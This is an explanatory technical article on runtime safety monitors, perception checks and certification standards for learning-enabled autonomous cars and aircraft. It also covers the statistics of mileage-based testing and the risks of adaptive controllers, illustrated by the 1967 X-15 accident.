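These designs assume that the monitor knows the vehicle's state. Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* that the usual Simplex design has a backup for the controller but none for perception. If detector B outputs no box for a stopped lorry, the main controller, the monitor and the backup all use data that shows an empty road. The monitor then calculates that the road is safe, which is correct for the data it received but wrong for the actual road.

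Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it. A car has no map of the pedestrians ahead, so its monitor needs another way to find them.

### An obstacle detector that engineers can analyse

One solution is to give the monitor its own obstacle detector that doesn't use a neural network. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under autonomous control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the vehicle failed to detect an obstacle in its path. In the fourth, the Tempe crash, the software's changing classifications disrupted its predictions. Their monitor therefore checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, since a car has to avoid a lorry and a fallen tree alike.

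Their detector uses lidar and simple geometry. Where neighbouring beams hit a flat road, the line between the points they hit is nearly level. Where they hit an obstacle, the line turns sharply upwards, and the algorithm marks an obstacle if the change in angle exceeds a threshold. From this geometry, the researchers derived a guarantee that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height is at least

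a × distance + b

where a and b here depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If the learned detector misses an obstacle that the geometric one finds, and the car could hit it, the monitor stops the car. The researchers tested this in simulation by deliberately causing the learned detector to miss obstacles.

In their air-taxi study, Bansal and colleagues adapt the idea to a vertical landing. If the monitor finds a missed obstacle in the way, the aircraft stops descending and hovers. The guarantee covers obstacles whose surfaces measure at least twice the gap between lidar beams in each direction. With beams one degree apart, the gap grows by about 1.7 centimetres per metre of distance, so the guarantee covers a half-metre-wide object only within 14 metres.

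This rule would limit the example car to about 10 m/s if the monitor had to guarantee that it would detect a pedestrian half a metre wide. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would extend the guaranteed range to 72 metres, enough for 20 m/s. The rule is cautious, and the detector may well find obstacles earlier. But the rule does not cover transparent or extremely absorbent surfaces, and engineers have to reduce the guaranteed range for bad weather.

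A second detector without such a guarantee would be less convincing. If the main detector completely misses one obstacle in 100 and the second misses one in 1,000, both miss one in 100,000 if their failures are independent. But if heavy rain causes both to fail, they could both miss as many as one in 1,000. Using a different sensor and method makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

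Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that Perception Simplex can also greatly reduce performance, even when the learned components work correctly. Perception Simplex can respond only by stopping the car, so in their design the monitor first reports the missed obstacle to the main controller, which plans a new route. The monitor stops the car only if the new plan is also unsafe.

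They also let the monitor use the lane lines that a neural network finds, so that it can ignore obstacles in other lanes. Designers of safety monitors normally avoid learned inputs. The researchers allow them under certain conditions, for example if the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's outputs. This stops an error in one from passing directly to the other, but glare or fog could still affect both.

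### Making the controller supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception is enough for cars. They argue that a monitor should be verifiable, intervene only when there is real danger, and prevent accidents in a wide range of normal conditions. These aims conflict in snow. Lidar beams reflect off snowflakes, so a simple monitor might brake only if at least 10% of the beams hit something nearby. A motorcycle could reflect fewer than that, but a threshold low enough to catch it could also stop the car for snow. Filtering the snowflakes out of the data would help, but it would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

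In *certified control*, the main controller does this difficult work and submits evidence that its action is safe:

1. The main controller filters out the snow by any method it likes, including a neural network.
2. It selects lidar points that show a clear lane ahead. The sensor has signed each point cryptographically, so the controller can't invent them.
3. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the whole lane and leave no gap wider than a set limit.

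If the controller misclassifies a branch as snow and removes the branch's points, the missing points leave a gap and the monitor rejects the evidence. The monitor therefore doesn't depend on the snow filter being correct.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when only confetti was near the car, and rejected it when the controller had wrongly removed the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part of the task.

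With one choice of gap limit, the evidence rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, it rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, which includes a car but not a motorcycle. The minimum width grows in proportion to distance, so at 43 metres it would be about 40 centimetres. A thin horizontal barrier, such as the arm at a car park entrance, could still fit between the lidar's 16 rows of beams. The evidence also covers only the lane, so a pedestrian about to step into it would not invalidate the evidence.

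Evidence for lane markings is weaker because their meaning is a social convention. Chow and colleagues built a second monitor that checks whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected lines that were faded or hidden behind queuing cars. The researchers don't report how often this happened. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they consider too slow for a real car.

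### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. It could work for tasks with no simple geometric test, such as recognising traffic signs. The National Academies recommend such a monitor for every learned component.

These monitors usually compare a network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones. But a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. A network trained to tell cars from lorries, for example, might represent a vehicle's size but not which way up it is. The monitor would then have little basis for distinguishing an overturned lorry from an upright one.

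Developers can test the monitor on unusual objects that they kept out of the training data. But the result is valid only if those objects are representative of the ones the vehicle will meet later, and the National Academies concluded in 2025 that nobody can check this before deployment. They reached the same conclusion about detectors that check whether a vehicle has left its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The vehicle's own errors can also produce unfamiliar inputs, a problem called closed-loop distribution shift.

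*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes monitoring the assumptions of an earlier safety proof instead. Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof assumes that no obstacle is present when the vehicle's software detects none, and that any obstacle it does detect is real. The monitor can check these assumptions only through the vehicle's own sensors, so it outputs a probability that they hold.

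The formula in the paper has these two assumptions swapped. A monitor that implemented it as written would check for missed obstacles only after the software had detected an obstacle. The error is easy to correct in a position paper, but it shows why the monitor needs verification too.

Some monitors check for more direct signs of failure. In *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, Gomez, Griggio and colleagues combine satellite positioning with a learned system that estimates a car's motion from camera images. Their monitor gives each source less weight when its quality drops, and blocks the camera system if an image stays frozen for two seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 40 metres in that time. The researchers chose the thresholds by trial and error in simulation. If both sources fail, the monitor can only raise an alarm, and another part of the car has to bring it to safety.

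### False alarms and repeated switching

Operators may turn off a monitor that intervenes too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary recovery. The developers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and designed the system to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery would become impossible.

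A driverless car has no pilot to switch off its monitor, but its developers can weaken the monitor to prevent false alarms, as Uber did by delaying braking for one second. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce one every minute or two.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, report more encouraging results for a small rover in a corridor about two metres wide. A neural network steered the rover using lidar distances. A separate monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as it approached an obstacle, and stopped it if it got too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They recorded no false alarms and no missed obstacles.

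However, the researchers had made the safety zones at the sides smaller to avoid false stops in the narrow corridor. They justified this partly by noting that the network could never request more than 1 m/s. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's output, which removed that limit and invalidated that part of the justification, although the rover still finished the course. The experiment also tested a learned controller, not learned perception, and the network and the monitor used the same lidar distances.

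Control can switch back and forth repeatedly even when every alarm is correct. Suppose the example car is 43.3 metres from a stopped lorry and the monitor brakes at once, without using the half second allowed for delay. A tenth of a second later, the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s and is 41.4 metres away, while the rule now requires only 41.1 metres. If the monitor returns control immediately, the main controller may speed up and force the monitor to brake again.

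Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. After a safety stop, Nesti and colleagues' rover waits for a person to confirm that it may continue. Requiring this confirmation would be inconvenient for a taxi.

### What if there is no safe stop?

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup needs a different safe state. Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in an obstacle-free circle, or staying in a safe orbit for a spacecraft. This gives the main system or a remote operator time to solve the problem, but an aeroplane must land before its fuel runs out. If it can land only with the learned runway detector, the backup only delays the need for that detector.

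If a car stops on a freeway, other vehicles may hit it from behind. Chow and colleagues call emergency braking on a highway with no obstacle ahead "clearly unacceptable", and they doubt that handing control to a human driver is a good alternative, because people become less attentive when they have little to do. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be safer, but the backup would have to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and change lanes between other vehicles, which would require much of the perception that the designers wanted to keep out of it.

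### Is the learned component out of the safety argument?

For some hazards, a monitor and a simpler backup controller can largely carry the safety argument. If a car drives slowly enough to stop within the guaranteed range of a geometric detector, and stopping is safe, engineers can argue that it will avoid large, solid, stationary obstacles whatever its neural network does. The argument still depends on the lidar, the brakes and assumptions about the obstacles' surfaces, but engineers can test these much more directly than they can characterise a network's response to every image. Closed-loop distribution shift is also less of a problem, because the guarantee applies wherever the network steers the car, as long as its conditions hold.

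When a monitor's reliability is only statistical, the main controller still affects the risk. Suppose the monitor and backup fail in one of every 10,000 dangerous situations. If the main controller causes a dangerous situation every 1,000 kilometres, the car has an accident every 10 million kilometres on average. If it causes one every 10 kilometres, the car has an accident every 100,000 kilometres. That failure rate may also change with a new main controller, which can lead the car into different situations. Hobbs and colleagues accept that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

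Other hazards have no simple physical test. Lidar distances alone can't show whether a traffic light is red or whether a police officer is waving the car through. *Towards Certifiable Safety in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bansal and Sha, 2025) recommends certifiable classical software for safety-critical functions, but acknowledges that many tasks that now depend on learning have no such alternative. For those tasks, the monitor would need its own learned component, and engineers would have to show that this component was reliable in the loop.

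## What do certifiers ask for, and what if the component continues to learn?

For tasks that no simple monitor can check, a developer has to persuade an authority to accept the learned component itself. Authorities have long-established procedures for accepting software, but these assume that people wrote the software from requirements.

### Requirements, code and tests

DO-178C, the main software standard in aviation, requires more evidence the more dangerous a failure would be, from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, up to level A. Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer turns this into a line of code with two conditions. At level A, engineers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with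 the gear down.

They also measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If tests written from the requirements never run a particular line, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there. ISO 26262 applies similar methods to the electronics and software of cars. Both standards depend on explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the design, as Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain in *AFE 87*, the report of an aerospace project whose members included Boeing, Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

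Neither tracing nor coverage works for a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway", so engineers can't trace the requirement to particular weights. Coverage is uninformative because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. DO-178C can still be used to establish that the software multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but not that those weights produce the required behavior.

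### When the specification is a dataset

The National Academies found in 2025 that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors miss things (a camera can't see behind a lorry) and partly because the components are statistical. They also found that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all the examples. If a stopped school bus appears in one frame out of 10,000, a network that misses every such bus loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Correcting mistakes on 0.02% of the ordinary frames would improve accuracy more, even if none of those mistakes matters.

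The National Academies suggest replacing a single average accuracy figure with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. For each scenario, developers set an accuracy target and plot how accuracy improves with more training data to estimate how much data they need to reach it. They can set much stricter targets where errors do more harm. Separate teams then write their own data requirements, and close agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are sound.

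This would stop a network from achieving better average performance by doing worse on school buses. But whoever writes the catalogue may list things that happen on roads and leave out situations that the car creates for itself. Someone who writes "merging onto an expressway" is probably picturing a car in the middle of its lane, not one that its own lane detector has already steered half a metre to the left.

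### What aviation regulators ask for now

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has the most detailed scheme. Under its March 2024 guidance, the system as a whole still has to meet written requirements, as usual. For the learned part, the guidance adds *learning assurance*, a set of planned checks that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers have to show that their data are correct and representative, that the model is robust, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. They also have to quantify how much worse the model may perform on data it was not trained on.

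Under its guidance, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned constituents contain no level A or level B items, because there is no agreement yet on how to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels. The runway guidance system of Balduzzi and colleagues could therefore qualify as a level C cockpit display, but not as a level A autopilot input. European guidance is least developed for uses where the network closes the control loop by itself.

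A pilot's presence does not necessarily make the display safe either. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

None of this guidance is binding yet. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is already law, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to it in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its next guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August. The draft covers reinforcement learning and what EASA (2026) calls advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent.

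The FAA has started from individual projects instead. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, and it agrees on the detailed requirements with each applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe one such agreement for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function for its low risk, since it is at level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, which sets a precedent for certifying neural networks, though a weak one for those that control the aircraft.

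Both agencies are helping to write a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The work began with a gap analysis by SAE International. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why existing standards could not be reliably used for AI. EUROCAE, the European partner, invited comments on a full draft in August and September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International (2025) then aimed to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE listed a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. After publication, the standard will become one accepted way of meeting the law only if the agencies adopt it, as they did DO-178C.

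According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft standard pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished model. It wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Estimator B shows the limits of such a list. B would score very well on expected error. A sensitivity test could expose its fault, because its output drops sharply as the state passes 1, and a strict check of data coverage could also expose it. But neither test would show whether the fault is dangerous, since that depends on the controller's gain.

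### Rules for the road

ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A network that misses a pedestrian at dusk because its training data contained few such pedestrians has not malfunctioned in this sense. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from known ones, and test for unknown ones. Experts who met in 2024 called ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" for judging machine learning (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

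ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers data, training, testing and monitoring, and calls for an argument that the AI component meets the vehicle's safety requirements for that component. UL 4600 calls for a safety case that covers the whole product, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving.

Companies can choose to follow these documents, and a law or contract can require it, but they are not laws. UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, and it sets requirements for what the car does. In the original version, the car has to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision, as that vehicle enters the lane, is more than

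relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

provided that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For a vehicle that is 10 m/s slower, this comes to 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The rule does not mention a detector. A missed frame matters only if it makes the car brake too late.

The UN forum that writes these regulations has also drafted a broader one for automated driving, which it planned to adopt in mid-2026. The draft combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests of the vehicle and monitoring in service. The US does not apply UN regulations of this kind. Manufacturers there certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so no federal agency has to approve driving software in advance, though the regulator can demand a recall afterwards.

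### Which schemes demand closed-loop evidence?

Troubitsyna and colleagues reject a safety score for a learned component, because safety is a property of the system. They would measure the component's performance and work out separately what the system needs from it, but nobody has a general method for doing so.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, compares two networks that use a wing-mounted camera to estimate a simulated aircraft's distance from the centreline as it rolls along a runway. When tested alone, the first network had a small bias on one side of the line, and the second made substantial errors far out on the other side. Both still kept the aircraft on course satisfactorily because the controller was robust. A strict limit on the network's error might therefore have rejected the second network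 unnecessarily.

When the researchers simulated a patch of dirt on the lens, the first network did better overall but could not perform its task with the dirt in certain places. The second network had the advantage of being less sensitive to where the dirt was. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so the 3,000 runs needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% would take 150 hours for one network in one set of conditions.

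| Scheme | Status in autumn 2026 | Evidence about the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and proposals | Not binding | Tests against system requirements, as for any aircraft system |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, applied project by project | Same |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Due in 2026, levels C and D only | Checks after the model is built into the system |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Tests of the vehicle in chosen scenarios |
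| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Component requirements derived from vehicle safety |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An argument about the whole vehicle, with tests the developer selects |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Track and road tests of the whole car |

Regulation 157 sets the most direct requirement, but its tests cover a limited set of manoeuvres, so a car can pass them all and still encounter an untested situation, such as a cut-in in fog. The aviation schemes require a much deeper examination of the learned component, and rely on ordinary system tests to show that the whole aircraft behaves safely. Engineers who follow these schemes still have to explain why the component's permitted errors are harmless in flight. A perception contract is meant to provide that explanation.

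### Could enough miles replace the argument?

A regulator could ignore the components and ask only how often the cars kill someone. In the US, slightly more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven. The 3/n bound for test samples also applies to miles, so the cars would have to drive 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below one death per 100 million miles.

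A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover the required distance. One death during the test would raise that distance to about 474 million miles, and two would raise it to 630 million.

These figures assume an extremely safe car. A car that is only 20% safer than the standard, with 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, would have several deaths before it collected enough data. It would need to drive more than 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of passing the test.

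Large commercial fleets can reach some of these numbers. Waymo's 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025 were about a third of the smallest. But the calculation treats all the miles as trials of one system, and the software changes before a fleet can drive that far. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year and receives new software every month would need three years to reach 300 million miles. By then it would have run 36 versions for about 8.3 million miles each. If a version had no deaths, its own miles alone would support only the claim that its death rate is below 36 per 100 million miles.

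The earlier miles do count for something, but how much depends on what engineers can show about the change. If they can show that an update makes the car at most 10% more dangerous, the upper limit on the death rate rises by 10%. After twelve such updates it has roughly tripled, since 1.1^12 ≈ 3.1. (Most updates presumably make the car safer. The limit rises because nobody has proved it.)

Even the 10% is hard to justify for a component in the control loop. In Zhu and colleagues' racing-car results, the car strayed further from the ideal path with a network that had a far smaller error, and Waymo's school-bus incidents continued after the update meant to stop them. A small improvement in a component's test score does not limit how much the risk of a crash may have changed. Counting non-fatal crashes can give an answer sooner because they are more frequent, but only if their rate rises and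 falls with the rate of deaths.

### A controller that changes itself

Monthly updates at least leave a month in which the software is fixed. If the component learns while it drives, there is no such period. Let θ stand for the numbers that learning changes, such as a network's weights. The loop then has two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e), θ(t)))

θ(t+1) = L(θ(t), what the car has just observed)

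The first is the familiar closed loop, except that the controller g depends on θ. The second is the learning rule. An inspector who tests the car on Monday tests it with Monday's θ. By Friday, θ has changed in a way that depends on where the car went during the week, so two cars that were identical when they left the factory no longer have the same controller.

The learning rule L does stay fixed, so in principle engineers could certify L instead. They would have to show that the car is safe with every θ that L could produce. This can be manageable when L adjusts a single number, but a network with a million weights adds a million variables to the state, and proofs are barely feasible when the state has four.

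A car that keeps learning on the road also has no correct answers to learn from. If the toy car with the constant error treated its own estimates as the truth, it would settle left of the centre and find no error to correct, however long it trained.

### The X-15 accident

Long before they used neural networks, control engineers built controllers that changed themselves. The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from the lower atmosphere to the edge of space. Its control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the controller needs a high gain there, but the same gain is far too high in dense air.

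In the example plant, let b be the effect of a command, so that x(t+1) = 1.1 × x(t) + b × u(t), where u is minus the gain times x. At high altitude, with b = 0.1, a gain of 6 halves the state at each step. At lower altitude, with b = 1, the same gain multiplies the state by 1.1 − 6 = −4.9, so at each step the aircraft swings to the opposite side, almost five times as far as before.

One of the three X-15s had a self-adjusting controller, the MH-96. It kept raising its gain until it detected the start of a small, rapid oscillation, then lowered the gain, so it didn't need a table of air densities. It had worked on dozens of flights.

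On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the aircraft's controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off his heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He came out of the spin in a dive at around 118,000 feet, high enough to recover. But the MH-96 had begun to oscillate, which kept it from lowering the gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

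Investigators concluded that Adams let the aircraft turn off course because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. The adaptive controller didn't cause that error, but it then removed the chance of recovery, in a situation unlike its earlier flights. Those flights showed that the system adjusted itself well in normal conditions, but they gave little indication of what it would do after a spin.

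### Stable on paper

By 1980 theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and his colleagues showed that the proofs depended on the designer's model leaving nothing out, a condition that no real machine meets.

Their best-known example uses the simple model

rate of change of y = −y + 2u

If the controller sends u = −k × y, then y shrinks at a rate of 1 + 2k, so any positive gain k is safe, and a larger one only makes y settle faster. Rohrs and colleagues then added a small, realistic lag between the command and the plant. The lag dies away about 15 times as fast as the plant, and most engineers would leave it out of a model. With the lag included, the loop is unstable if k exceeds about 17.

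A fixed controller with k = 1 would never notice. But the adaptive controller changes k as it runs, at a rate proportional to

error × y

where the error is the difference between y and the value it should have. Suppose a small vibration disturbs the measurement of y. The vibration appears in both factors, so their product contains the square of the vibration, which is never negative. It keeps pushing k upwards, even when the controller is already doing its job. In one simulation the output settled near its target, stayed there for a long time, and then grew without limit.

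According to the theory, a rising k was harmless, so the design did not limit it. Engineers have since learned to make the controller stop adapting when the error is no larger than the noise, or to keep k below a ceiling. These remedies work well in many applications, but engineers have to know about the lag to choose a ceiling below 17. Rohrs and colleagues had shown that stability proofs can fail, not that adaptive controllers usually do.

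A test of the finished controller might miss the fault too. On the first day k is small and the loop is stable, and any test that ends before k reaches 17 shows no fault.

### Learned or learning?

Regulators have responded by keeping learning out of operation. The FAA's roadmap separates *learned* systems, which do not change in service, from *learning* systems, which do, and its first approvals will focus on learned systems. Redman and colleagues reached the same conclusion for commercial aviation in 2020. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its current proposal does not permit continuous learning in certified environments. Developers are expected to train the model offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

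According to Collins Aerospace, civil certification assumes that engineers specify and verify correct behaviour completely before operation. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that a system able to modify its behaviour at runtime contradicts this assumption in many ways. Continued learning also complicates accident investigation. Investigators can run the recorded images through a fixed network and see the same output, but with a learning system they would first have to reconstruct its state at the time of the accident.

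However, freezing the network removes only one of the two feedback loops. The frozen network still steers the car into new states, and the world keeps changing. If a new kind of delivery robot appears on the pavements, a car with last year's network could get less safe every month even though its weights stay the same. This is why the National Academies consider retraining unavoidable.

The usual compromise is to freeze a version, record what happens, retrain and release the next one. This resembles DAgger in that the new data come from states the car itself has reached. But what the fleet records depends on its own policy. If the current version always avoids a difficult junction, the recordings contain almost nothing about that junction, and the next version may be the first to drive through it.

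Repeated releases also make passing a test weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers keep adjusting and retesting unsafe versions, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Collecting new test data for every release avoids some of this problem, but more frequent updates require more data collection.

Developers must also review the evidence again for each release. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's guidance, even moving the same model to different hardware requires an analysis of which objectives developers must meet again. Troubitsyna and colleagues want safety cases that developers can re-evaluate partly by computer, to keep up with quick release cycles, but companies don't yet agree on how to structure such a case. A slow review also creates a danger, because vehicles keep running the old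 version, with its known faults, until the review is finished.

The strongest case for learning in operation is that some changes happen too fast for a new software release. A road can ice over within a minute, and an aircraft can lose part of a wing. A controller that adapts immediately might cope, whereas retraining by the developer would come too late. These changes mostly affect the vehicle's dynamics, which a few numbers can describe. A car that learns only how well its tyres grip could keep that estimate within set limits, and engineers could test the brakes at both limits and at many points in between. They have no comparable way to test everything that a pedestrian detector might become if it retrained itself while the car was in use.
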